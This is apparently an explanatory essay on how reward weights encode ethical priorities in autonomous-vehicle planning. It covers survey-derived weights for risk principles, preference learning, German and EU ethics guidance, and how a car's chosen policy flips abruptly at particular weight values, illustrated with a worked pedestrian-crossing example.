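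The planner also has a responsibility term, which gives less weight to the risk faced by people who break traffic rules. The survey didn't cover this term, and the simulation left it out because the simulated road users never react to the car. The work therefore leaves open how far a car should discount the safety of a pedestrian who crosses on red.

### Nine questions and a triangle

The survey, called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, ran online. In each question, participants chose between two options that gave two anonymous people different combinations of collision probability and harm. Participants judged as outsiders with no stake in the result, following Rawls's idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know which position they will occupy.

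Question 6 offered this choice:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | B | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Certain harm of 0.6 | Certain harm of 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Option B | No harm | 20% chance of a harm of 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Participants saw only the probabilities and harms. The last three columns follow from the formulas, with no exponent on M. Option A has the lower cost when

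0.5·w_B + 0.2·w_E + 0.6·w_M < 0.1·w_B + 0.2·w_E + 1.0·w_M

which simplifies to w_B < w_M. Someone who picks A accepts two certain injuries to spare one person a one-in-five chance of the worst harm. The answer reveals that this participant gives more weight to the worst harm than to average risk.

Because the three weights add up to one, the possible settings form a triangle with one principle at each corner. Question 6 cuts the triangle in half along a line from the equality corner to the middle of the opposite side, and each answer rules out one half. Questions 1 and 7 compare the other two pairs of weights in the same way. The remaining six questions test whether each weight is above one sixth and whether it is above one half. Nine consistent answers leave a small patch of the triangle, and the centre of that patch gives the participant's weights. If the answers contradict each other,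 the method picks the point that violates them least, measured by its distance from the lines.

Geisslinger excluded participants who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of the original 273. Their mean weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 11.7% for equality and 34.7% for maximin. Individual weights varied widely, with maximin spanning about 85 percentage points, and no single setting dominated. But most participants gave equality less than 20%.

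For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights reproduced all nine answers. This would happen about 7% of the time with random answers, so most people were answering consistently. The result is weaker evidence that the three principles capture how people think about road risk, because the questions contained only probabilities and harms. The model fitted another 29 participants badly, and none of them took up the survey's invitation to explain how they had decided.

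The respondents were also mostly men (about 80%), mostly between 20 and 30, and mostly from Germany. They found the survey through LinkedIn or a journal article about the planner. Geisslinger says the results are not representative and presents the survey mainly as a method.

The bias could still change what a car does. In Question 8, option A gives one of two people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.9 and leaves the other safe. Option B gives one person a 90% chance of a harm of 0.5 and the other a certain harm of 0.6. Under the survey's scoring, A has the lower cost only if the Bayes weight is above 50%. The mean was 53.5%, so a group whose mean was four points lower would have reversed the choice.

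### What the weights did in simulation

Geisslinger ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios under six settings. Four used the principles, either one at a time or combined using the survey's mean weights. A "selfish" setting counted only the risk to the car itself, and a baseline had no risk term. The table shows the total estimated harm from all the collisions that occurred.

| Setting | The car itself | All other road users | Vulnerable road users (included in the others) | Total |
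|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey mean | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish setting, the survey weights cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half but raised harm to the car itself by 0.51. In any one scene, the selfish and survey-weighted cars drove almost identically. The difference appeared only in the total harm over many scenes, so a tester who watched a handful of drives could easily miss it.

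Some of the differences in the table are too small to support a ranking. A harm of 1.0 is the worst possible outcome for one person, and the gap between Bayes and the survey mean for vulnerable road users is 0.08, less than a tenth of that. A single severe collision could erase even equality's 0.69 advantage over Bayes. The totals also don't represent ordinary traffic, because many of the scenarios are deliberately hard and the other road users follow fixed paths. A car behind may run into the planner's car when a real driver would have braked.

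Maximin's result is much too poor to explain in this way. Maximin is meant to protect whoever is worst off, but it did worst of the three principles for every group. Used alone, it caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as Bayes did. The likely cause is that M ignores probability. To avoid a remote chance of a harm of 0.6, a maximin planner will accept a near-certain collision with a harm of 0.5. Geisslinger raises this objection when introducing the principle, and gives it as a reason to use maximin only in combination with other principles.

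Equality did best for vulnerable road users, although its formula has no term for them. This was partly because it shifted harm to the car itself, and total harm was more than a third higher than under Bayes. Someone choosing between these principles by their descriptions would probably expect maximin to protect cyclists best. The survey participants saw only questions with probabilities such as 20% or 80%, not what the principle would do in traffic, where collision probabilities are usually tiny. They might have given maximin less than 35% of the weight if they had seen the table.

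It is also doubtful whether 35% means the same thing in the planner as it did in the survey. Geisslinger argues that using the same model for the questions and the planner avoids a bias towards any principle. But the numbers in the questions match an M without an exponent, while the planner applies an exponent that the engineers chose to make the term similar in size to the others. Changing the exponent changes how much the worst harm counts relative to average risk, even if the weight stays at 35%. This may be why the survey mean, with over a third of its weight on maximin, produced almost the same harm as Bayes alone.

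### Averages, and a question nobody asked

The mean weights also hide disagreement. Suppose one participant gives Bayes 80% and maximin 20%, and another does the reverse. Their average is 50% each, which ranks the two options in Question 6 exactly equal, although both participants had a firm view on that question. In the real survey, participants were split on Question 6, with no clear majority. The mean weights favour Bayes, so on this kind of choice the planner follows one group while appearing to represent everyone.

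Geisslinger concedes the point and calls the mean a compromise rather than a consensus, since everyone in a group has to agree to a consensus. The proposed remedy is a future survey that shows people a setting and asks whether they could accept it, instead of asking for their own view. Researchers would look for a setting that most people, or ideally everyone, could accept. This seems a better test of whether weights are legitimate. A person who prefers maximin might still accept a planner that leans towards Bayes, and the present answers don't show whether they would. But there may be no setting that nearly everyone accepts.

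A larger gap concerns speed. In the simulation, the planner's full cost was another weighted sum:

total cost = w_risk · (risk cost) + w_speed · (departure from target speed) + w_lane · (distance from the planned route)

The engineers found these three outer weights by experiment while building the baseline planner, and kept them fixed throughout. No survey question mentioned speed or arriving on time. Participants therefore influenced how the car divided risk among people, but not how much risk it took to reach its destination.

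That omitted trade-off matters a great deal. Adding the risk term with the survey's weights cut total harm from 28.68 to 15.21, while replacing Bayes alone with the survey's mix changed it by 0.31. A car that gave risk a low weight would still drive too fast past a school, even if it distributed danger exactly as the participants wished.

Geisslinger and colleagues do say that how much risk society will accept in exchange for mobility is an important question for public debate. Their answer is the fixed limit on risk, which Geisslinger suggests basing on the safety of human drivers and on studies of what people accept. Adding speed to the survey would be difficult because the number of questions needed for the same precision grows exponentially with the number of principles, and the nine questions already took people five to ten minutes. A simpler option would be a separate survey on just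 the trade-off between risk and delay, with the results reported as an indifference point.

### Training an agent on people's preferences

Geisslinger's participants set weights on principles that engineers had written down in advance. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* does without such principles. People compare pairs of examples and say which behaviour is better, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred example a higher score. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

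P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

People are expected to choose either option equally often when the scores are equal, and to choose A about 88% of the time when it leads by two points. Training then pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high score.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, applied this to crashes that braking can't prevent. Their agent has three choices: stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each described by 40 numbers such as the car's speed and the pedestrians in each possible path, and held back 40 for testing. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied the relevant moral philosophy, supplied the preferences. The agent's reward combined their judgements with a basic safety reward:

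R = 0.3 · (basic safety reward) + 0.7 · (learned reward)

The researchers compared the agent's decisions with a utilitarian rule that picks the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The agent's choice matched the rule's in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained the agent on a reward built for the task, agreement peaked at 90.3%.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice or inaction over redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have hurt fewer people, and that the agent faithfully learned this preference. Psychologists have found a similar reluctance to cause harm by acting, so the explanation is plausible. But the paper infers the raters' preference from the agent's behaviour and gives no tally of their choices. Self-sacrifice is also an odd explanation for a low score, because the scoring rule counts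 only pedestrians, and sparing them at the passengers' expense would normally have complied with it.

The pattern of mistakes raises more doubt. The agent never swerved left, although left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A reluctance to swerve would reduce turns in both directions, but this agent did swerve right. It is hard to think of a moral conviction that allows swerving right but forbids swerving left. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences. At least part of the result therefore looks like an artefact of training.

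Two raters are enough to show that human feedback can move an agent far from a rule its designers had in mind, which is a useful warning to anyone who assumes that feedback makes a car more ethical. But the sample is too small to show what people in general prefer. If only half the population held some view, two people picked at random would still share it a quarter of the time. With so few raters, the reward model also can't average out one person's quirks. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge these problems and limit their finding to this pair.

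This method still relies on hand-picked weights, because the researchers, not the raters, chose 0.3 and 0.7. They also rescaled the learned reward and limited it to between −3 and +3, so human disapproval can lower the total by at most 2.1 points. Even if a rater believes that a car must never do something, the agent receives only a modest, finite penalty for doing it.

### Inferring values from behaviour

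Researchers can also try to infer people's weights from what they do. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, present a method that learns how well each course of action serves a given value. It also learns the weights a particular person gives to the values, which they call that person's value system. The method learns from pairwise comparisons and from demonstrations. For demonstrations it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person acts to maximise some unknown reward and searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour. They tested the method on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai.

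The main difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a driver always takes the motorway, which is both faster and safer than the back roads. Any mix of weights on speed and safety fits this choice, so a researcher could watch a thousand trips without learning how the driver trades one for the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that correlations between values complicate their route-choice task. Only situations in which the values conflict provide useful evidence, and conflicts that involve risk to pedestrians are rare and dangerous. The researcher would also have to decide whether the behaviour deserves imitation. Drivers who pass cyclists too closely show how much weight they give to cyclists' safety, but they might not defend that weight if asked.

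Most of these methods assume that a weighted sum describes people's values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each person a set of weights that add up to one, which keeps individual disagreements visible where a single average would hide them. But it requires every weight to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out strict priority by definition, even for someone who would never trade a pedestrian's safety for time. An engineer who reads the weights as evidence that people accept trade-offs would be mistaking an assumption of the model for a finding.

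*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses people's judgements to learn a reward component for each objective, rather than to learn the weights. Each comparison between two stretches of behaviour is made under a given set of weights, so the preference can reverse when the weights change. The method then trains a policy that accepts any weights as input. Learning rewards this way could help to define what passengers count as a comfortable ride, which is hard to write down by hand, but it does not determine how much comfort should count against safety.

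There may also be no stable weights to find. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions, with little deliberate calculation. They still accept weights as a simplification that makes values computable. On that view, weights from a survey or from behaviour summarise how people responded to particular situations, and an engineer needs fresh evidence before relying on them in other situations.

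### What official ethics bodies rank

Governments have also asked experts what a car should prioritise. The German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and people from the car industry. The commission published its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in 2017.

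Under the commission's clearest ranking, a car in an unavoidable accident must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to a person. This priority is strict and easy to check against a reward function. For example, Li and Okhrin's equal penalties for hitting a cyclist and leaving the road break the rule wherever leaving the road would damage only the car. The commission recognised some awkward cases, since damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill and damage to a power grid could black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule was technically feasible and would do the most good in most accidents.

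For choices between people, the commission mostly lists what a car must not do. Software must not distinguish between victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition. It must not offset one victim against another, and people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. But general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission could not agree on what to do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them, and it recommended further study. It also held that occupants do not always have to come second to innocent people outside the car.

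The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving is less absolute about putting safety before other goals than its rules suggest. The rules give protecting people precedence over "all other utilitarian considerations", but in discussing drivers who override the automation, the commission's report also states: "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." The commission leaves such decisions to a democratic weighing of interests. Its report gives engineers a general priority for safety over speed, but no value for the weight on speed.

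In 2020, a group of 14 experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its minimum requirement is that automated cars cause no more physical harm than conventional driving. No category of road user, such as cyclists or passengers, may face greater risk, and benefits such as less congestion can't make up for an increase in harm. The requirement applies to every new model and update, so a manufacturer can't offset a worse version against a better one.

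This gives engineers a test for weights but doesn't supply the weights. In Geisslinger's simulation, the equality and maximin settings both did more harm to the car itself than the planner with no risk term did. Against that planner as the benchmark, both settings would have failed, while the Bayes and survey-mean settings would have passed for every group. The proper benchmark is human driving, which the simulation did not include, and the expert group left researchers, manufacturers and policymakers to define how to measure it.

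Geisslinger notes that European rules from August 2022 forbid fully automated vehicles from giving the lives of people outside lower priority than those of people inside. This excludes the selfish setting, but the other settings with a risk term remain possible.

The two bodies differ on how to share safety improvements. The German commission thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The European group wants cars to reduce disparities between road users. If cyclists suffer more than their share of harm for the time they spend on the road, regulators may require cars to behave differently around them.

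Geisslinger considers both demands met. But compared with the planner without a risk term, the survey weights cut harm to vulnerable road users by 81% and harm to the car itself by 23%. These reductions fit the European aim well but are hard to describe as equal. An engineer who wanted equal reductions would need different weights from one who wanted to correct existing disparities. The European group leaves the question of whether special protection for vulnerable road users is acceptable to research and public deliberation.

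## Finding the weights at which the order flips

Once designers have set a weight, from a survey or their own judgement, they need to know how far it could move before the car's priorities changed. Most small changes to a weight leave the best policy the same, but at particular values the best policy switches abruptly to a quite different one. This happens because a car often has to choose between separate actions, such as going ahead of a pedestrian or waiting. Changing a weight moves the score of each option smoothly, but the behaviour changes only when one score overtakes another.

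### A crossing with three policies

In this invented example, a car repeatedly drives over the same pedestrian crossing, and its designers can choose from three policies. For each policy, the designers count conflicts, meaning near misses in which somebody has to brake hard or step back, and measure the average delay.

| Policy | Conflicts per 1,000 passes | Delay per pass (seconds) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
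| Crawl | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Slow | 1 | 4 | −w − 4 |
| Keep speed | 5 | 0 | −5w |

The reward is −w·conflicts − delay, where w is the weight on pedestrian safety. The total penalty is 5w for keeping speed, w + 4 for slowing down, and 9 for crawling. Keeping speed and slowing down have equal penalties at w = 1, and slowing down and crawling have equal penalties at w = 5. The best policy is therefore to keep speed when w is below 1, slow down when w is between 1 and 5, and crawl when w is above 5.

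Each threshold is an exchange rate between conflicts and delay. At w = 1, preventing one conflict per 1,000 passes is worth a second of delay on every pass, or about 17 minutes over the 1,000 passes. At w = 5, it is worth about 83 minutes.

Raising w from 0.99 to 1.01 barely changes the best available reward, which goes from −4.95 to −5.01, but it cuts conflicts from 5 to 1 per 1,000 passes and increases the delay from 0 to 4 seconds. Raising w from 1.01 to 4.99 doesn't change the driving at all, so an engineer who tried weights of 2, 3 and 4 might conclude that the weight hardly matters.

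### Weight margins

At w = 1.1, the weight is only 10% above the flip at 1. At w = 2.2, it would have to fall by a factor of 2.2 or rise by a factor of nearly 2.3 to change the car's behavior. Because the margin is a ratio, the safest value between two flips is their geometric mean, here √(1 × 5), or about 2.24. The midpoint, 3, is less safe because a rise of two thirds takes it to the upper flip at 5.

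A margin calculated for one weight at a time can overstate how robust the choice is. Suppose delay has its own weight, starting at 1. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice. With w initially at 2.2, the car still slows down if the safety weight is divided by 1.5 or the delay weight is multiplied by 1.5. Making both changes lowers the ratio to 0.98, and the car keeps its speed.

Researchers can calculate the whole safe region. *An Inverse Method for Policy-Iteration Based Algorithms* (2009) starts from a given set of weights and computes the condition under which the best policy for those weights stays best. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) does something similar for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It describes the region by a set of linear inequalities on the changes in reward.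 According to the paper, the sensitivity analysis built into standard optimisation software can't give the exact boundary because it varies each reward separately.

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports experiments that steered an already trained robot policy towards requested routes. A weighted sum matched the best results only in a narrow range near w = 1. The best weight also depended on the step size of the steering. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8 but dropped to 55.6% at 32, while a weight of 0.1 worked at the largest step size and did worse at the smallest. At large weights the success rate recovered only because the robot had stopped following the requested preference, so checking the success rate alone would have missed the flip.

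### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose the designers add a fourth policy, late braking, with 3 conflicts per 1,000 passes and 3 seconds of delay. It is on the Pareto front because slowing down has fewer conflicts but a longer delay, and keeping speed has no delay but more conflicts. But late braking does not have the highest reward at any value of w. Its reward is −3w − 3, which beats slowing down only when w is below 0.5 and keeping speed only when w is above 1.5.

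Late braking therefore lies outside the convex hull, like the compromise between speed and comfort in the first section. A designer who thought late braking was the fairest option could not get it by tuning w.

A car that randomly chose to slow down on half its passes and keep speed on the rest would average 3 conflicts and 2 seconds of delay, which is the same number of conflicts as late braking but less delay. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove more generally that every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of positive weights if policies may randomise, but that weights can miss some of them if policies may not.

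But randomising gives the designer little extra control. At w = 1, slowing down and keeping speed both have a reward of −5, and so does every mixture of the two. At any other weight, no mixture of them is best. To get the half-and-half policy, an engineer must set the weight to exactly 1 and then hope that training settles on that mixture. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on two objectives. With equal weights, every mixture scores 0.5.

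Random choice also has an ethical drawback. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, observes that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random-number generator, and asks how anyone would explain this to practitioners. It would be even harder to explain to a pedestrian whose near miss depended on a random choice.

Changing how the objectives are combined can also make late braking the best policy. Qiu and colleagues favour *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best possible value by a weight and minimises the largest result. In the crossing example, this means minimising the larger of w·conflicts and delay. At w = 1, crawling scores 9, slowing down 4, late braking 3 and keeping speed 5, so late braking has the lowest score and is chosen.

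It wins for any w between 0.6 and 1.33, but the order still flips, now at 0.6, 1.33 and 9. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) remove the jumps in the outcome by smoothing the same formula. They prove that each setting of the weights then has exactly one best combination of outcomes, which changes gradually with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proof relies on randomised policies to fill the gaps between fixed ones, so the agent may again be choosing by coin toss. Linear weights are still ubiquitous, according to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), because they are simple to use and easy to interpret.

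### The same weight on a quieter street

Now suppose the car drives on a quieter street, where conflicts are ten times rarer under every policy. Slowing down leads to 0.1 conflicts per 1,000 passes and keeping speed leads to 0.5, while the delays are unchanged. The thresholds move from 1 and 5 to 10 and 50. A weight of 2.2, which was well between the two thresholds on the busy street, is now below both, so the car keeps its speed.

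In cost-benefit terms, this is how a weight should work. On the busy street, slowing down prevents 4 conflicts per 1,000 passes and adds 4,000 seconds of delay, or 1,000 seconds per conflict prevented. On the quiet street, the same delay prevents only 0.4 conflicts, or 10,000 seconds per conflict prevented. A weight of 2.2 makes one conflict count as much as 2,200 seconds of delay, so slowing down is worth it on the busy street but not on the quiet one.

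Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a transport system that trades delay against pollution. Its operators buy pollution credits on an open market, so the weight is an actual price. When that price changes, the best plan may change too, and that would not be a failure.

Someone who believes that pedestrian safety comes before delay will object that people crossing a quiet street deserve as much protection as people crossing a busy one. The car no longer slows down on the quiet street, so if conflicts are rarer there only because fewer people cross, each person who does cross faces five times the risk of a person crossing the busy street. The priority the designers stated made no exception for quiet streets.

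No single weight fixes this, because the car slows down on the busy street when w is between 1 and 5, and on the quiet street when w is between 10 and 50. Designers could count conflicts per pedestrian instead of per pass, which would bring the thresholds together in this example. Or they could take safety out of the trade-off by making it a constraint. Roijers and colleagues point out that any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all the constraints.

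The two views also differ on how much a flip matters. Suppose the right weight is 1.1 but an engineer sets it to 0.95, so the car keeps its speed. Measured at the right weight, the mistake lowers the score by 0.4 seconds per pass, from −5.1 to −5.5. A cost-benefit analyst can treat that as a minor loss, but the mistake is serious to someone who cares about the order, because it makes conflicts five times as common.

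Conditions other than traffic can have the same effect. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, imagine an agent that can earn 10 points by crossing a treadmill or 1 point by going the other way. The best policy is to cross if the treadmill is slightly slower than the agent, but to go the other way if it is slightly faster, because the agent then can't get across. The rewards are the same in both cases. A wet road could similarly change the best policy for a car that could only just stop in time on a dry one.

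### When behaviour drifts instead

Not every choice has a flip point. Suppose a car can pick any speed v, measured in units of 10 metres per second, and that its reward is v − w·v², with the second term standing for risk. The reward is highest where its slope, 1 − 2wv, is zero:

v = 1 / (2w)

The car drives at 10 metres per second when w = 0.5, 9.1 when w = 0.55, and 5 when w = 1. Increasing the weight by 10% always lowers the speed by about 9%. There is no threshold, because the car can drive at any speed in between and each speed is best at a different weight.

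A designer in this situation has to supply the threshold from knowledge of brakes and sight lines, because nothing in the reward identifies it. If the car can stop in time only below 7 metres per second, the weight must be above 0.71, and the margin is the distance between the chosen weight and 0.71.

Even when an agent's control is continuous, its best action can change abruptly as a reward weight changes. A car approaching a pedestrian can choose any speed. A high speed takes it past before the person steps out, and a low speed lets the person cross first, but speeds in between bring both to the same spot at the same time. The best speed will therefore jump from high to low at some weight.

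Sudden flips can also look like gradual drift when a tester averages over many places. If a hundred crossings have different numbers of pedestrians, each has its own threshold. As w rises, the car starts slowing down at one crossing after another, and its average speed falls in small steps that may look like a smooth curve. At any one crossing, the car's behavior still changes suddenly.

### Why values are stable and choices are not

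*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) sets out a theory of when these jumps occur. The paper is mainly about language models, but its central theorems cover any discounted reinforcement learning problem that meets some standard mathematical conditions. They concern the *action value*, the expected discounted total reward from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

Action values change continuously with the reward. If no reward at any step changes by more than δ, no action value changes by more than

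δ / (1 − γ)

Changes to the rewards add up over the steps, as the waiting penalty does at the blocked road. With γ = 0.99, changing every reward by at most 0.01 can change an action value by at most 1.

The policy then picks the action with the highest value, and at this step a small change in the reward can make the policy change abruptly. Xu proves that the policy changes continuously if every state has a single best action under the present reward and all rewards close to it. Under that condition, if the car has a fixed list of actions, a small enough change in the reward has no effect on the policy.

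These results imply that if the best action in a state leads the next best by g, it remains the best under any change in the rewards smaller than g·(1 − γ)/2 per step. Under such a change, its value can fall and the other's can rise by less than half the gap each. With a lead of 4 points and γ = 0.99, the rewards can change by just under 0.02 per step. This limit is cautious because it allows for the rewards changing in the worst direction at every future step, so in practice the action may remain the best under much larger changes.

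When two or more actions tie for best, there is no margin. In the proof, Xu takes a state where the policy picks one of the tied actions, then adds a tiny amount, ε, to the value of another. One can work backwards from the new values to a reward function that produces them exactly, and it differs from the original by at most ε·(1 + γ). However small ε is, the other action is now the only best one. Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent this, because a policy that picked each of two tied actions half the time will pick one of them every time after the change.

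This proof allows any small change to the reward, while an engineer adjusting a weight can change the reward only through the component that weight multiplies. Two actions may tie at every value of w, for example if they lead to the same number of conflicts and the same delay. A tie is a flip point for w only if the tied actions differ in how much of the weighted component they collect, as slowing down and keeping speed do at w = 1.

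Xu also extends the theory to several rewards combined by weights that may depend on the state, but that version holds the weights fixed and changes the rewards. The single-reward theorem is the right one for adjusting the weights, because a small change in a weight makes only a small change in the total reward if the reward component it multiplies is bounded.

When two options otherwise score the same, a minor reward term can decide between them. Li and Okhrin penalise hitting a cyclist and leaving the road equally, so a slight difference in speed reward would determine which of the two a car did. Xu calls this a tie-breaker effect and notes that designers can use it by adding a small reward for the behaviour they prefer among tied options. Designers of driving rewards should do this wherever comfort or speed would otherwise decide an ethical choice.

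How often ties occur depends on the problem. Xu argues that they are common in language, where many answers earn the same reward. Ingebrand and colleagues expect the best policy to be continuous in the reward apart from sparse jumps, and report that they haven't met exceptions in practice. Their example is an agent whose reward is c times its position. It should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative, so the best policy jumps only at zero. The crossing example has two exact ties, and a weight chosen without regard to them will almost certainly miss both. The practical danger is a near tie, because a rounding decision or a slightly different simulator could reverse the order.

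Xu's experimental evidence is weaker than the proofs. Xu trained two language models that could also process images, using three reward models for each and slightly changing only the safety one. The two models performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-value tests. This fits the theory, but there was only one training run for each version of the safety reward model, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference. Xu acknowledges that the theory describes the best possible policy, while real training adds noise.

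*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks for agents that take weights as an input, shows that jumps can make training harder. Sharp changes in the objectives produced large gaps between neighbouring policies on the Pareto front. Agents trained on those tasks reproduced the front less accurately, and with more variance, than agents trained on a smooth version. A car with an adjustable comfort setting could be hard to train near a flip for the same reason.

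### What a randomised policy changes

Many training methods reward a policy for keeping its choices varied, a technique called *entropy regularisation*. The best policy then picks each action with a probability that rises with its value:

P(action) is proportional to e^(value / α)

The temperature α sets how random the policy is. As α approaches zero, the policy goes back to picking the best action every time. The table applies this formula to the choice among the three original crossing policies, with α = 1.

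| w | Keep speed | Slow | Crawl | Conflicts per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 39.9% | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| 1.1 | 39.7% | 59.2% | 1.2% | 2.6 |
| 2.2 | 0.8% | 93.5% | 5.7% | 1.0 |

With randomness, conflicts decrease gradually around w = 1 instead of dropping abruptly. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts conflicts from 3.4 to 2.6, compared with 5 to 1 without randomness. However, a car with a weight of 1.1 now causes more than twice as many conflicts as one that always slows down. Even at 2.2, it keeps its speed on about one pass in 130.

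Xu proves that the probabilities in any state can shift by at most δ / (2α(1 − γ)), where δ is again the largest change in the reward. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026), which studies very large groups of interacting agents, likewise lists two standard ways to avoid jumps: a clear gap between the best action and the rest, or a randomised policy of this kind.

The guarantee is weak for a car that looks far ahead. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit reaches 100% once the rewards change by 0.02 per step, so it no longer rules anything out. Raising α tightens the limit but makes the driving more random. If engineers remove the randomness before deployment by having the car always take the most probable action, the flip in the crossing example returns at exactly w = 1.

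Entropy regularisation therefore makes the policy less sensitive to the reward weights without making the priority any firmer. Few people would say that a car puts pedestrians first if it yields to them 59% of the time near the threshold, even though its behaviour does not flip abruptly there.

### Listing the flip points

When the candidate policies are known, finding the flips takes only arithmetic. A tester runs every policy through the same scenes and records its total for each reward component. For each pair of policies, the tester then calculates the weight at which their rewards are equal:

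w = (delay of A − delay of B) / (conflicts of B − conflicts of A)

Most of these ties don't matter, because some other policy does better at that weight. A tie is a flip point only if no other policy beats the tied pair there. With late braking included, the crossing example has six pairs:

| Pair | Tie at w | Reward of the pair | Best other policy there | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and late braking | 0.5 | −4.5 | Keep speed, −2.5 | No |
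| Keep speed and slow | 1 | −5 | Late braking, −6 | Yes |
| Keep speed and late braking | 1.5 | −7.5 | Slow, −5.5 | No |
| Keep speed and crawl | 1.8 | −9 | Slow, −5.8 | No |
| Crawl and late braking | 2 | −9 | Slow, −6 | No |
| Slow and crawl | 5 | −9 | Late braking, −18 | Yes |

The same method works for a reward with a dozen weights if the tester varies one at a time. Everything except the chosen component then acts as a fixed number, as delay does here. To cover changes in several weights at once, the tester needs the full set of inequalities. The tester should also list the thresholds separately for each kind of traffic, since they can move as far as they did on the quiet street.

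The list depends on measured conflict rates, which are uncertain because conflicts are rare. A tester who watched the slow policy for 1,000 passes may have seen just one conflict. If that policy's true rate is 2 per 1,000, the flips are at 1.33 and 2.5, and raising a weight of 2.2 by less than 14% would make the car crawl. The flips are therefore worth recalculating with the highest and lowest plausible counts for each policy.

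Leaving out a candidate policy can also mislead the tester. If engineers improved late braking so that it caused only 1.5 seconds of delay, it would become the best policy for weights between 0.75 and 1.25. A car with a weight of 1.1 would then switch to it, and conflicts would rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 passes. Trying a range of weights may not reveal a missing policy, because at most one policy is the single best at each weight. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) proves that some planning problems with v policies at the corners of the convex hull need at least v test weights to detect every possible omission.

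Using earlier results to choose each test weight is more efficient than spacing the weights evenly. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) uses a search based on *corner weights*, the weights at which the best policies found so far tie. At the crossing, the search would start with the extremes and find keeping speed at w = 0 and crawling at a very large w. These two policies tie at w = 1.8, where the search would find that slowing down is best. That creates new ties at w = 1 and w = 5. No other policy does better at either weight, so the search is complete.

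*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that this kind of search ends, because there are only finitely many corner weights to test. The proof assumes that the computer can find a best or very nearly best policy for each weight it tries. When each policy has to be trained, the flip points are estimates.

The search only needs to keep a *convex coverage set*, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* defines as a subset of the convex hull that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. For the crossing, this set consists of crawling, slowing down and keeping speed. The convex hull can be infinite when policies may randomise, because it includes every mixture of two policies that tie at a flip.

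Designers can show this short list to the people affected, along with the conflicts and delay for each policy. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. If the people affected choose slowing down, a weight near 2.24 gives it the widest margin on the busy street. If they choose crawling, any weight above 5 produces that policy, though *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) shows that in some control problems a finite weight can't reproduce a strict order. The designers should also show people late braking, which the search leaves out. If people prefer it, the designers will have to change the reward, because no value of w will produce it.

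## Computing weights that guarantee a stated order

On the busy crossing, any safety weight above 5 makes crawling the best policy, as does strict priority for pedestrians. A weighted sum can therefore produce the same behaviour as a strict order, at least in some places. Researchers in and around Barcelona have used this to build a method called *ethical embedding*. Designers state the order of the objectives, and an algorithm computes weights under which every best policy respects that order. This is the strongest case for using weights to express ethical priorities, because nobody has to guess the weights.

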